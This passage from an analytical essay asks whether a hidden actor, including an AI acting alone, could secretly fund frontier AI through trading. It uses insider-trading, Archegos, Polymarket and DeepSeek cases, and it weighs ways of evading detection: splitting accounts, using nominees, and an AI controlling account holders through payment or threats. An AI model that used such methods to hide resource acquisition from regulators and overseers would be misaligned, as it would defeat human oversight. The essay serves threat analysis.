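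In July 2022 the SEC announced three cases that began with the center's work, charging nine people who together had made more than $6.8 million. One of them was a trainee FBI agent who had secretly read about a planned merger in papers belonging to his girlfriend, a lawyer. Although the center had started from trading patterns, each case depended on inside information about a company.

To tell skill from luck, an investigator compares a trader's average return with the typical size of a chance result, the standard error. The evidence grows with time:

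number of standard errors = Sharpe ratio × √years

A trader with a Sharpe ratio of 2 reaches 2 × √4 = 4 standard errors after four years. A trader with a ratio of 6 passes 4 standard errors within six months and reaches 6 in a year.

But regulators watch a great many people, and some of them will be very lucky. Suppose the SEC tested 50 million accounts whose owners had no skill at all, and their results followed a bell curve:

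| Standard errors above zero | Accounts that get there by luck | Time needed with a ratio of 2 | Time needed with a ratio of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 million | 1 year | 6 weeks |
| 3 | 67,000 | 2 years 3 months | 3 months |
| 4 | 1,600 | 4 years | 5 months |
| 5 | 14 | 6 years 3 months | 8 months |
| 6 | Probably none | 9 years | 1 year |

A threshold of 2 standard errors, the usual standard for a single trader, would produce a useless list of suspects. Even at 4, the list would contain about 1,600 people who were only lucky. If 400 real insiders had equally good records, four out of five suspects would be people who were only lucky. Investigators therefore need either a much higher threshold or a second clue, such as a job at a law firm that worked on the mergers.

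The table simplifies real results. Extreme results are more common than a bell curve predicts, and an investigator also has to allow for rising markets and for strategies that win steadily until they collapse.

Linking a trader's accounts makes steady winning much faster to detect. Suppose a trader with a ratio of 6 spreads independent bets evenly over ten brokers. Each broker sees a tenth of the bets and a ratio of 6 ÷ √10, or about 1.9. A broker would need more than four years to reach 4 standard errors, while a regulator who combined the accounts would need five months. The anonymous customer ID is therefore more useful for detecting a steady winner than the names the SEC deleted, as long as the trader buys shares and options under one tax number.

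### The hacked earnings reports

The case of Vladislav Klyushin, the owner of the Moscow technology company M-13, shows how statistics can help convict a trader. Between 2018 and 2020, he and his associates made about $93 million by trading on stolen earnings reports. Hackers had broken into two filing agents, which help listed companies submit their reports to the SEC, and had read the results before publication. The group bought shares in companies with good news and bet against those with bad news.

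Predicting earnings correctly is legal, so prosecutors had to show that the group's success came from the hacked computers. An SEC economist checked which filing agents were used by the companies the group had chosen, and found that the group had traded overwhelmingly around the earnings of the two agents' clients. If the choice of agent had made no difference, the chance of such a pattern would have been less than one in a trillion.

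A simplified example with invented numbers shows how such tiny probabilities arise. If the two agents served half of all listed companies, a trader who ignored which agent a company used would pick one of their clients about half the time. The chance of doing so 40 times in a row would be ½ to the 40th power, or slightly less than one in a trillion.

This test measures whether trades are connected to a particular source, not how profitable they are. An AI that predicted earnings from public data would have no reason to prefer companies that used one filing agent over another, so it could be as successful as Klyushin's group and still pass. Its trading record would attract attention, but investigators would not find the kind of evidence used to convict Klyushin.

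The jury also heard about the hacking and saw messages between the conspirators. It convicted Klyushin in February 2023, and a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison. Swiss police had arrested him in 2021 while he was on a skiing holiday, but his alleged accomplices stayed in Russia, where American courts could not reach them. Klyushin returned to Russia in a prisoner exchange in August 2024. A government that identifies a trader cannot always stop them, especially if another state protects them.

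### Jane Street in India

In the Indian case, a regulator began to investigate Jane Street's strategy because the firm went to court to protect it. In April 2024 Jane Street sued its competitor Millennium and two traders who had moved there, accusing them of taking a secret strategy that had earned about $1 billion in 2023. Jane Street tried to keep the details out of the public record, but it emerged at a hearing that the strategy involved Indian options. The companies settled in December 2024.

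By then the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the market regulator, had begun to examine Jane Street's trades. According to SEBI's order, the examination started with the press reports about the lawsuit. The exchange already had records of the trades, and Jane Street's Indian accounts were registered with the authorities. The foreign firm had earned about a billion dollars in one year from a market in which most small investors lose money, but apparently this had not prompted an investigation.

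On 3 July 2025 SEBI temporarily barred Jane Street from Indian markets and seized about $567 million that it called unlawful gains. It calculated that the firm had made about $4.3 billion in India between January 2023 and March 2025. The main accusation was manipulation, which according to SEBI worked like this:

1. In the morning, Jane Street bought large amounts of bank shares and futures on them, which pushed up an index of bank shares.
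2. While the index was high, it used options to make a much larger bet that the index would fall.
3. Later in the day it sold the shares and futures, which pushed the index down. It lost money on them but made far more on the options.

SEBI estimated that the trading on 17 January 2024, the most profitable day in its order, made about $88 million on options and lost about $7 million on shares and futures.

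Jane Street denies manipulating the market. It says that the options and the shares implied different values for the same index, and that its trades narrowed the gap. This is a normal form of arbitrage and, like the alleged manipulation, involves buying one and selling the other. SEBI argues that the options positions were far too large for arbitrage to explain. After Jane Street deposited the money, SEBI allowed it to trade again in July 2025. In September, Jane Street appealed to India's Securities Appellate Tribunal, complaining that SEBI had withheld documents the firm needed for its defence. SEBI's order was interim and did not settle whether Jane Street had broken the law.

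A hidden actor would not bring such a lawsuit, but it could face the same accusation. If its large orders moved the prices that determined the value of options it owned, a regulator might suspect it of moving those prices deliberately, even if it was only trading on a forecast.

### Madoff's impossible returns

Regulators can also fail to act on a correct warning that reported returns are impossible. Bernard Madoff paid old clients with money from new ones, while claiming to earn it by buying shares in large American companies and protecting them with options. He reported gains of roughly 10 percent a year with hardly any losing months, which gave a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5.

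Harry Markopolos, an analyst at a rival firm, tried to copy Madoff's strategy for his employer and realised that it could not produce the reported results. He first warned the SEC in 2000. In a longer memo in 2005, he noted that Madoff's fund had reported only seven losing months out of 174. An annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 174 months is more than nine standard errors above zero, so luck could not explain it.

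Markopolos also argued that Madoff was managing so much money that there were not enough index options to protect it in the way Madoff described. Markopolos considered two explanations. Either Madoff was trading illegally ahead of his brokerage customers' orders, which Markopolos thought unlikely, or the whole fund was a fraud.

The SEC's inspector general later found that the agency had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had carried out two investigations and three examinations. Its staff never checked his trades with an independent source. In 2006 they asked Madoff for his account number at the central depository that holds American shares. He later said he had expected them to call the depository and discover the fraud within days. They did not follow up properly, and the fraud lasted until December 2008, when clients tried to withdraw more money than he had.

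The SEC's failure to catch Madoff is encouraging for a hidden actor, but the comparison has limits. Madoff was a respected figure who had chaired the Nasdaq stock exchange, and regulators might be less lenient with an unknown company. The SEC also created its Analysis and Detection Center and its whistleblower programme after this failure. On the other hand, a proper check would have exposed Madoff because his trades did not exist. The trades of a laboratory with a superior AI would all be real, so officials who checked them might close the case more confident than before that nothing was wrong.

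### How much illegal trading regulators catch

Researchers have tried to estimate how many insiders trade without being caught. Patrick Augustin, Menachem Brenner and Marti Subrahmanyam examined options trading before 1,859 American takeovers announced between 1996 and 2012. Before about a quarter of the announcements, people traded unusually large amounts of options on the target company. These were often cheap short-term options that pay off only if the share price rises sharply, which is what somebody who knew about the takeover would want to buy.

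The researchers checked for innocent explanations, such as rumours, news and takeovers that outsiders could have predicted, but these left more than half of the unusual trading unexplained. The SEC had brought insider-trading cases over only about 8 percent of the takeovers. The difference suggests that many insiders escape but does not prove it, because unusual trading is not necessarily illegal. An AI that traded on takeovers it predicted from public information would leave a similar pattern.

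Vinay Patel and Tālis Putniņš, of the University of Technology Sydney, accounted for insiders who escape detection. They jointly estimated the probability that somebody trades on inside information before an announcement and the probability that the authorities catch them if they do. They separated the two using factors that should affect mainly one of them. For example, a bigger budget for the regulator makes detection more likely but does not give anyone new information to trade on.

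They estimated that insiders trade before about one in five mergers and one in 20 quarterly earnings announcements, and that the authorities detect and prosecute only about 15 percent of these cases. The result depends on how well those factors separate crime from detection, so the true figure could be quite different. Still, both studies indicate that most illegal trading around major announcements probably goes unpunished.

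Repeat offenders are much less safe. If every illegal trade carried a separate 15 percent chance of prosecution, someone who traded before ten announcements would have a 20 percent chance of avoiding prosecution altogether, and someone who traded before 20 would have a 4 percent chance. The real risk probably grows faster, because investigators who catch a trader once will also look through the earlier trades.

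These estimates measure how often a crime leads to a prosecution, so they are of little help in judging whether an actor that obeys the law would be noticed. A lawful trader could be noticed many times without appearing in the figures.

### Success that breaks no law

In 2014 the market maker Virtu Financial disclosed that it had lost money on only one of its 1,238 trading days from 2009 to 2013. If its daily results followed a bell curve, that would imply a Sharpe ratio of about 50, which is far too high to be luck. The obvious explanation was that Virtu made a very large number of small trades and held its positions only briefly. It published the figure to attract investors, and sold shares to the public the following year.

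Any search for improbably successful traders will rank firms like Virtu near the top. Regulators have to set these firms aside to find the criminals, and they could easily set aside a company that trades with an unusually good AI too. Its trading may be legal, as long as it relies on its own analysis and plans and betrays nobody's trust. An investigator who establishes this has no more work to do, because the SEC's job is to enforce securities law, which doesn't require its staff to find out who has the world's best AI.

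The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. An employee can therefore become rich by reporting a fraud, but will get nothing from this programme for reporting that their employer has a superhuman AI and is obeying the law, though they could still go to a journalist.

For a lawful actor, the fourth premise is therefore weak as a claim about who knows the facts, but stronger as a claim about what people do with them. The actor's brokers will know its name and profits, and regulators can find out both, but they may have no reason to investigate further. An actor that breaks the law, or hides its ownership through nominees or swaps, gives them a reason to investigate.

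The greatest risk for a lawful actor is that its successful trades might look like insider trading. An AI that often bought shares before takeovers or good earnings would produce the pattern that FINRA and the Analysis and Detection Center search for. It could avoid trading before such events, but would then give up some of its most profitable opportunities.

If the laboratory did trade, the SEC could demand documents from it and question its staff under oath. A human fund manager can answer with research notes, but the laboratory's best evidence of innocence would be the AI itself, with records showing how it made each forecast from public information. Lying to the investigators would be a crime, and refusing to explain would prolong the inquiry. The SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so the public might learn nothing, but some SEC officials would know that the laboratory's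 AI could predict what other traders could not.

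## Hiding who owns the trades

An actor that trades lawfully under its own name relies on officials not looking into it. It could instead try to keep its name off the trades, or divide them among several firms so that nobody sees the total. Public cases show how long such attempts lasted and what ended them.

### Archegos

Archegos Capital Management was a family office, a firm that managed only the money of the investor Bill Hwang and his family. In March 2020 it was worth about $1.5 billion and had positions of $10 billion. A year later it was worth more than $36 billion and had positions of $160 billion, according to the SEC (2022).

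The public saw almost none of this, because Archegos held most of its positions through swaps. The banks bought the shares and appeared in the records as their owners. American investors must publicly disclose their stake once they own more than 5 percent of a listed company, and the NZ Herald reports that Archegos switched from shares to swaps as it approached that level.

The banks knew who their client was, but not how much it had bought elsewhere. There were at least ten banks, according to Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC, CFTC and DOJ Charge Archegos and Principals*, and they had little or no view of one another's swaps. This matters because a bank judges its risk partly by how fast it could sell its holdings. Suppose a bank holds $1 billion of a company's shares for a client and could sell them in three days. If nine other banks each hold the same amount for that client, selling all the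 shares would take 30 days.

Banks ask their clients about this, but the CFTC (2022), the American futures regulator, alleged that Archegos misled its banks about its largest positions, its total exposure and its spare cash. In March 2021 the prices of its main holdings fell, and the banks demanded more money than it had. An inquiry commissioned by Credit Suisse found that Archegos told its banks on 25 March that it had $120 billion of positions and only $9 billion to $10 billion left. The banks rushed to sell the shares and lost more than $10 billion between them, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse and about $2.9 billion at Nomura.

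A jury convicted Hwang of fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 18 years in prison (Neumeister, *Archegos founder Bill Hwang sentenced to 18 years for fraud*, 2024). The chief financial officer got eight years, according to Law360's *USA v. HWANG*, while the director of risk testified against Hwang and avoided prison.

So it is possible to hide $160 billion of positions from the public, at least for a short time. But Archegos is a poor model for a hidden actor. Much of its wealth came from its own purchases, which pushed up the prices of shares it already held, and it could not have sold those shares without pushing the prices back down. It also depended on lying to its banks. An actor that told every bank the truth would reveal its total positions to all of them, and one that refused to answer could borrow much less.

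In December 2021 the SEC proposed requiring anyone with a very large position in such swaps to report it. The public would have seen the position and the holder's name, according to AIMA, a trade association for hedge funds. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025 and would have to issue a new one to pursue such a rule (SEC 2025).

Two other changes did take effect. Since November 2021, dealers have had to report each swap on a company's shares to a database the SEC can search, under rules the SEC adopted years before Archegos collapsed. In 2023 the SEC gave investors seeking influence over a company five business days to report a 5 percent stake, down from ten days. The SEC would therefore have a better chance of spotting a second Archegos, but rival banks and the public would not see much more than they did in 2021.

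### The Soviet grain purchases of 1972

A state did better by buying quickly and never needing to sell. In July and August 1972 the Soviet Union, which expected a bad harvest, bought about 440 million bushels of American wheat for roughly $700 million. *The Russian Wheat Deal* (Luttrell, 1973) puts the amount of wheat at 30 percent of an average American harvest. Soviet buyers negotiated separately and privately with several grain companies, so each company knew about its own sale but not the total.

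The buyer's identity was known. The American government had publicly agreed to lend the Soviet Union $750 million over three years to buy grain. The Soviet Union hid only how much grain it wanted and how soon, and it needed to hide this for just a few weeks.

The Soviet Union paid about $1.59 a bushel. On 15 August, after much of the buying, traders still expected wheat for delivery the following May to cost only $1.85. Wheat cost $2.71 by that May and $4.45 by August 1973. At that last price, the same wheat would have cost almost $2 billion, about $1.3 billion more than the Soviet Union paid.

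Secrecy accounts for only part of the $1.3 billion that the Soviet Union saved. Luttrell points out that bad weather cut harvests in other countries, Peru's catch of fish for animal feed collapsed, and a weaker dollar made American grain cheaper for foreigners. None of this was clear in the summer of 1972, so the Soviet Union was partly lucky.

American officials learned of the purchases gradually, mainly from the companies. The government subsidized exporters to keep the export price of wheat below the domestic price, and exporters had to register their sales to collect the subsidy. But they could choose when to register, and officials understood the scale of the purchases only late in the season. Meanwhile, the government kept the export price low and committed itself to more than $300 million in subsidies on Soviet and other purchases. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits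 the government for Congress, concluded that the government's trading rules were inadequate for dealing with a single state buyer that knew all of its own plans, while each seller knew only part of them.

Since September 1973 exporters have had to report their sales weekly. According to GAO's *Agricultural Export Reporting Issues* (1978), the system did not work as an early warning because it did not cover sales still being planned. The Federation of American Scientists (1973) had already noted that grain companies often sold to their own subsidiaries abroad, so a report might not show who would finally get the grain.

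The Soviet Union profited from a secret about itself, as Hirshleifer thought Whitney could have done with the cotton gin. It did not need to forecast prices better than American traders did. A state with a secret AI programme could do something similar by ordering chips or electricity from several suppliers before any of them realises how much it needs. This would save money once but would not provide a regular income.

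### Accounts in other people's names

A trader can also open accounts under other names, so that even the broker does not know the real owner. In October 2019 the SEC sued 18 people, most of them living abroad, for manipulating the prices of about 3,000 American securities. According to the complaint, they made more than $32 million in about four years. Two of the traders used other people's accounts after brokers raised concerns about their own, according to SEC Actions' *The SEC and Data Analytics*.

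Each manipulation was tiny. One in 2014 earned $941, and another in 2018 earned $6,003. Several brokers still noticed suspicious patterns and sent warnings, but accepted the traders' invented explanations. One trader said his software had selected the shares.

The SEC's staff linked 15 people's accounts to one man because the same computers and internet connections had been used for accounts in different names, and money had moved between the people's bank accounts. The anonymous customer IDs in the CAT could not have linked the accounts alone, because they connect only accounts that share a tax number.

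The complaint's claims are allegations. It accuses the group of manipulation, which would give brokers more reason for suspicion than lawful forecasting would. But an AI that controlled dozens of accounts would leave the same kinds of connections, because somebody has to send the orders and collect the profits.

This approach might also require thousands of people. The complaint names 24, including six who were not accused of wrongdoing but allegedly received some of the money. Together they made about $8 million a year, or about $330,000 each. At that rate, a hidden actor would need about 6,000 people to earn $2 billion a year. A better trader could earn far more through each account, but large accounts attract more questions from brokers.

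### Well-timed bets on Polymarket

On Polymarket, a prediction market, a contract pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 7 cents means bettors give the event about a 7 percent chance. Users can trade under invented names, but anyone can see what each account has bought.

Between 27 December 2025 and 2 January 2026, a new account bet about $33,000, mostly on American troops entering Venezuela and President Nicolás Maduro losing power by the end of January. American forces captured Maduro on 3 January, and the account made a profit of about $410,000. Journalists and social-media users noticed the unusual bets soon afterwards. In April, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a soldier who had allegedly helped plan the raid. They say he tried to hide his identity once people began to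 discuss the bets.

Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, and jury selection for his trial began on 7 December 2026. His lawyers argue that he could have relied on public information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US soldier goes on trial over $400,000 Polymarket bets on Maduro raid*. An AI that had predicted the raid from public information might have placed the same bets, and they would have looked just as suspicious at first.

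In another case, an account called AlphaRaccoon made about $1.2 million by betting on information from Google, including its annual list of popular searches. In December 2025 people were already asking whether the account's owner worked at Google (Edelstein, 2026, *Google Engineer Charged In Polymarket Insider Trading Case*). In May 2026 prosecutors charged a Google engineer who, they allege, risked about $2.75 million on the bets (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). In September the engineer's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges.

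Israeli authorities opened an investigation after a third account made more than $150,000 by correctly predicting Israeli strikes on Iran in 2025. In February 2026 they charged two people with offences related to using military secrets to place bets, but Protos' *Israeli soldier allegedly used military secrets to gamble on Polymarket* notes that nobody has confirmed a link between them and the account.

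Polymarket also looks for such traders. By August 2026 it had referred dozens of them to the Justice Department, according to Tupikova (2026), *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*.

In both American cases, prosecutors identified the person behind a pseudonym in less than six months. They had two advantages that they might lack against a hidden AI. Few people could have known about the raid or the search data, so investigators had a short list of suspects, and the markets were small enough for a few bets to stand out. We don't know how many well-timed bets went unnoticed, because only the conspicuous ones lead to charges.

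### What an owner has to disclose

American brokers must collect and verify a new customer's name, address, date of birth and tax number. If the customer is a company, the broker generally must also identify a person who controls it and anyone who owns at least 25 percent of it. These people are called beneficial owners, to distinguish them from the companies or nominees that may be named on the paperwork.

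In 2021 Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, under which millions of American companies were to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime unit. The register was meant for investigators and banks, not the public.

Court cases delayed the register, and in March 2025 FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States. A final rule made the exemption permanent on 14 August 2026. Only some foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still have to report, and they can leave out American owners, as Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* explains. FinCEN will also delete what Americans had already reported, according to the Treasury Department's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026).

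This helps a hidden actor much as removing names from the CAT does. The broker still has to know who owns the company, but an investigator must first find out which broker to ask. Britain publishes the names of people who control British companies, while the European Union's highest court ended general public access to such registers in 2022.

Taxes are harder to avoid. American brokers report many customers' sales to the tax authority, and more than 100 countries exchange information about foreigners' accounts every year. An American company with a trading profit of $2 billion would owe about $420 million in federal tax and would have to state the profit on its return. Tax officials are not allowed to publish this information, but it can leak. A contractor went to prison in 2024 for giving journalists the tax records of thousands of wealthy Americans.

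Tax records also helped to expose TGS's founders and Medallion's borrowing. A hidden actor that evades tax to avoid such exposure commits a crime and gives the tax authority, one of the best-informed parts of the government, a reason to pursue it.

### The price of splitting

Dividing the trading among more accounts makes each one less remarkable, but more people have to keep quiet. To compare these two effects with invented numbers, suppose the earlier trader with a Sharpe ratio of 6 spreads independent bets evenly over several brokers. Assume a broker is sure of the trader's skill once the evidence reaches 4 standard errors, and that a different person holds each account and has a 2 percent chance per year of revealing the arrangement.

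| Accounts | Time until one broker is sure | Chance that everyone keeps quiet for five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 months | 90% |
| 5 | 2 years 3 months | 60% |
| 10 | 4 years 5 months | 36% |
| 20 | 8 years 11 months | 13% |
| 50 | 22 years | 0.6% |

If the actor trades through one account, the broker will soon know that its customer is remarkably good at trading. If the actor spreads the trades across 50 accounts, no broker is likely to discover this from its own records, but someone involved will almost certainly talk. The secret would be more likely to last if the people involved were more loyal, and less likely if the authorities combined the brokers' records or one careless payment linked the accounts.

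Splitting trades among several account holders and banks also costs money. The account holders want to be paid, and each bank requires its own deposit. A trader who bets on one oil company and against another can often put down a smaller deposit if one bank holds both positions, because their risks partly cancel out. If two banks each hold one position, both require the full deposit. Splitting the trades also doesn't reduce how much they move prices, because the same orders still reach the same market.

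The most serious risk of hiding ownership may be legal. Lying to brokers about who owns an account can turn otherwise lawful trading into fraud. Anyone who knows about the lie could then report it to the SEC and perhaps collect a share of the penalties, whereas the SEC pays no reward for reports of lawful trading.

### Which actor could hide best

A state has the most ways to hide its ownership. It can give public money to a trading company and classify the records. Its own banks can hold the accounts and refuse to answer foreign regulators, although these banks still need foreign brokers and counterparties to trade in foreign markets. Those firms would know they were dealing with a state's bank, but might not find this unusual, since governments and central banks already trade in large amounts.

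A state is less able to control its own officials. They might copy the AI's trades in their own accounts, as insiders apparently traded on the coup plans, and their sudden profits could expose a programme that the state had hidden well.

A laboratory would have to hide its trading from people who have a right to inspect its finances. Its auditors check where its money comes from, and accounting rules generally require it to include the profits of any company it controls in its accounts, so moving the trading into a subsidiary would not hide it from them. Investors would ask about a large new source of income. The laboratory could tell them the truth and require confidentiality, but any investor, auditor or lawyer who knew might talk. A private laboratory could perhaps avoid questions from the public by describing the income vaguely as "investment gains", but a false description would deceive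 its investors.

A small group trading its own money has fewer outsiders to satisfy, which helped TGS's founders stay out of the news for so long. But they had no superior AI to conceal, and nobody at a rival laboratory was asking what had happened to former colleagues.

An AI system acting alone has the weakest position. It could hold cryptocurrency without giving anyone a name, but many cryptocurrency transactions are permanently public, and it would normally have to pass an identity check to exchange a large sum for ordinary money. To trade shares or futures through a regulated broker, it would need a person or company to open the account. Some of the people involved might not know they were working for an AI, which would limit what they could reveal.

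But the account holder would legally own the money. A human trader could threaten to sue an account holder who kept the profits, though a court case would make the arrangement public. An AI can't sue, so it would have to rely on loyalty, payment or threats. The more successful its trading became, the more each account holder would gain by keeping the money.

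## What the profits would buy

The fifth premise is that a hidden actor can turn its profits into more capable AI. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund firm that trades with AI, has done this openly. It used its income to buy chips and later to start DeepSeek, the laboratory whose R1 model preceded the fall in Nvidia's shares in January 2025.

### How High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng co-founded High-Flyer in 2015, and the firm made its first share trade with a deep-learning model in October 2016. It spent 200 million yuan (about $27 million) on a computing cluster, Fire-Flyer I, and in 2021 spent 1 billion yuan (about $137 million) on a bigger one, Fire-Flyer II. That year it also apologised to its clients for the largest loss in its history, according to Caproasia's *China AI Startup DeepSeek Billionaire Founder Liang Wenfeng (Age 41) Fortune Increased* (2026). High-Flyer set up DeepSeek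 in 2023 and paid for its research.

By the end of 2025 High-Flyer managed more than 70 billion yuan, and its funds had gained an average of 56.6 percent that year. Li Minghong, an investment director at another firm, estimated in Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder Liang’s funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026) that this could have brought High-Flyer more than $700 million in fees, assuming it charges 1 percent of the assets and 20 percent of the profit.

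A rough check supports the estimate. If the 70 billion yuan includes the year's gains, and clients neither added nor withdrew much money, they started with about 45 billion and gained about 25 billion. A fifth of that gain is 5 billion yuan, or about $700 million, and the 1 percent fee adds a little more. High-Flyer's actual fee terms may differ.

Not all of this income came from a trading edge. High-Flyer's main funds buy shares and try to beat an index, so they also gain when the whole market rises. Similar Chinese funds gained 35 percent on average in 2025. Fees on market gains can pay for chips just as well, but they shrink when the market falls.

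High-Flyer also earned its fees on other people's money. To make 5 billion yuan at a 56.6 percent return with only its own money, it would have needed almost 9 billion yuan, or about $1.3 billion. High-Flyer did not have to build up that capital first because clients supplied it, but a hidden actor could not easily advertise for clients.

None of this was done secretly. A consultancy ranked High-Flyer's returns, Liang said publicly that High-Flyer's research budget paid for DeepSeek, and DeepSeek published its models. The case therefore tests whether trading income can pay for advanced AI, but not whether anyone could do it secretly.

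In 2025, High-Flyer's estimated fees from managing money were enough to cover DeepSeek's spending on AI infrastructure, meaning rented servers, chips and other computing equipment. *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%* (张, 2026), a Chinese report that draws on the American news site The Information, puts that spending at about 1.2 billion yuan. The fees were about four times as much, and roughly 100 times DeepSeek's own revenue from selling AI, which was only about 48 million yuan.

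### Why DeepSeek took outside money

In the first seven months of 2026 DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan on infrastructure, more than double the fees High-Flyer is thought to have earned in all of 2025. DeepSeek's monthly spending on infrastructure was almost 16 times its 2025 level. Its revenue grew about tenfold but still covered only a small part of the spending.

DeepSeek took no money from outside investors until June 2026, when it raised about 50 billion yuan in its first funding round. Liang personally contributed 20 billion of that. The largest outside backers were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). A second round began in July with a target of another 50 billion yuan and ended at about 105.5 billion.

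| | Billion yuan | Approximate dollars |
|---|---|---|
| High-Flyer's estimated fees, 2025 | 5 | $700 million |
| DeepSeek's infrastructure spending, 2025 | 1.2 | $170 million |
| DeepSeek's infrastructure spending, January to July 2026 | 11 | $1.6 billion |
| DeepSeek's revenue, January to July 2026 | 0.475 | $71 million |
| Both funding rounds together | 156.5 | $23 billion |

*DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) puts the combined total at 156.5 billion yuan, about 31 times High-Flyer's estimated fees for 2025. If Liang earned his 20 billion yuan at High-Flyer, trading paid for about an eighth of the total.

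Liang had good reason to avoid investors, because he wants DeepSeek to concentrate on making its models more intelligent and they may prefer quick profits. He still took their money, though he kept control of the company in both funding rounds. This is the best available evidence that even a very successful trading firm can't keep paying for an AI laboratory near the frontier.

But DeepSeek probably had other reasons to raise the money besides need. At its early 2026 rate of spending, 156.5 billion yuan would pay for more than eight years of infrastructure, so DeepSeek either expects to spend much faster or wants a large reserve. *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (杨, 2026), which summarizes another report by The Information, says the second round doubled because Nvidia's best chips were getting more expensive and because DeepSeek wanted protection in case the AI boom turned out to be a bubble. DeepSeek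 also plans to list its shares in 2027, and some of its new investors make chips or run telephone networks, so they may be useful as partners.

High-Flyer's income was also unreliable. Eight of its nine investment products lost money in July 2026, when AI shares fell around the world, according to Channelchek's *DeepSeek’s Founder Is Playing a Different Game With His Hedge Fund*. Chinese quantitative funds had broadly recovered by August. Still, a laboratory that depends on trading profits may run short of money just when its rivals can buy chips more cheaply.

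### What the frontier costs

DeepSeek's well-known cost figure of less than $6 million covered only the final training run of one model. DeepSeek's infrastructure cost almost 30 times as much in 2025. A laboratory also pays for failed experiments, researchers, and the computers that run its finished models.

Final training runs have become expensive too. In 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that models then in training cost about $1 billion each and that he expected runs to cost $10 billion or more within about three years. But the total budget matters more to a hidden actor than the cost of the final run.

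OpenAI had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion. About $19 billion of the spending went to research and development, and almost $6 billion to sales, marketing and some other expenses, according to a report by the Chinese news agency 财联社, *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026). OpenAI's reported net loss of about $39 billion is a poor guide to its costs because about $30 billion of it was a non-cash accounting charge.

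Anthropic now spends even faster. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, so running the company cost about $17.6 billion in three months. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports the revenue and loss figures from the company's updated filing for its share listing. The filing also includes commitments to buy $895.4 billion of computing power, which Anthropic will presumably pay for over many years.

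The cost of data centres explains much of this. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said an AI data centre that uses one gigawatt of electricity costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's products.

A hidden actor would not need all of this. It would have no customers, so it would need no salespeople and no computers to answer the public's questions. OpenAI's $19 billion for research and development is therefore a fairer comparison than the full $34 billion. If the actor's AI can do research better than people can, each dollar it spends may also achieve more than a rival's.

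How much money the actor needs depends on why it is ahead. If it has found a much more efficient way to train models, it might extend its lead on a budget like DeepSeek's in 2025. If it is ahead because it has more chips, it must keep buying more chips than companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year. Those chips would also have been difficult to hide.

### A growth example

The following example is an illustration, not a forecast. A hidden actor starts with $100 million and earns 66 percent a year, Medallion's average return before fees. It reinvests everything until it reaches $10 billion, which is roughly the size at which Medallion stopped growing. Its capital after n years is

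$100 million × 1.66ⁿ

which reaches $10 billion after about nine years. From then on, the strategy can't absorb any more money. The actor takes out the profit every year, and 66 percent of $10 billion is $6.6 billion.

The actor's money grows exponentially only until it reaches the most the strategy can absorb. If the actor could keep reinvesting at 66 percent a year, the $10 billion would become almost $1.6 trillion after another ten years. With capacity fixed at $10 billion, it would earn $66 billion over the same period. Stories in which an AI gains control of the economy through trading usually leave out this limit.

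The first phase also produces no money for AI, because the actor has to reinvest all its profits. If it spends half of them each year, its capital grows by only 33 percent:

| Years | Capital if it reinvests everything | Capital if it spends half the profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 3 | $457 million | $235 million |
| 6 | $2.1 billion | $553 million |
| 9 | $9.6 billion | $1.3 billion |
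| 12 | $10 billion (the limit) | $3.1 billion |

An actor that spends half its profits needs about 16 years to reach $10 billion. Tax also slows growth. If the actor pays the American federal rate of 21 percent on its profits each year and reinvests the rest, its capital grows by about 52 percent a year and reaches $10 billion in 11 years. It then makes about $5.2 billion a year after tax.

Nine years is a very long time in AI. Nine years before December 2026, OpenAI had not yet released its first GPT model. An actor that started with $1 billion would need only four and a half years, but most small groups could not raise that much without explaining themselves. An actor that started with $100 million and tripled its money every year would need a little over four years, but it would have to earn much higher returns than Medallion did.

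Once the actor reaches the limit, its profits of $6.6 billion a year would equal a little more than a third of what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025. They would cover about five weeks of Anthropic's total costs at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. But they would be almost 40 times what DeepSeek spent on infrastructure in 2025, and more than twice its infrastructure spending at the faster pace of early 2026.

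If the actor's profits stayed the same, they would also buy less of a lead as rivals spent more. If the leading laboratories' budgets doubled every year, $6.6 billion would fall from 19 percent of a $34 billion budget to 10 percent a year later and 5 percent the year after. To keep up, the actor would have to find new strategies fast enough for its profits to grow about as quickly as the money other laboratories raise from investors.

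Jane Street's revenue in 2025 was larger than OpenAI's spending that year, but much of that revenue comes from businesses that a hidden actor could not copy.

### Is trading the best use of superior AI?

Even if trading pays well, a superior AI might earn more in other ways. Mollick expects markets to be the easiest place for it to make money fast, but the finance writer Byrne Hobart argues nearly the opposite in *Why It's Hard to Solve the Market*, a 2026 article in the newsletter Capital Gains.

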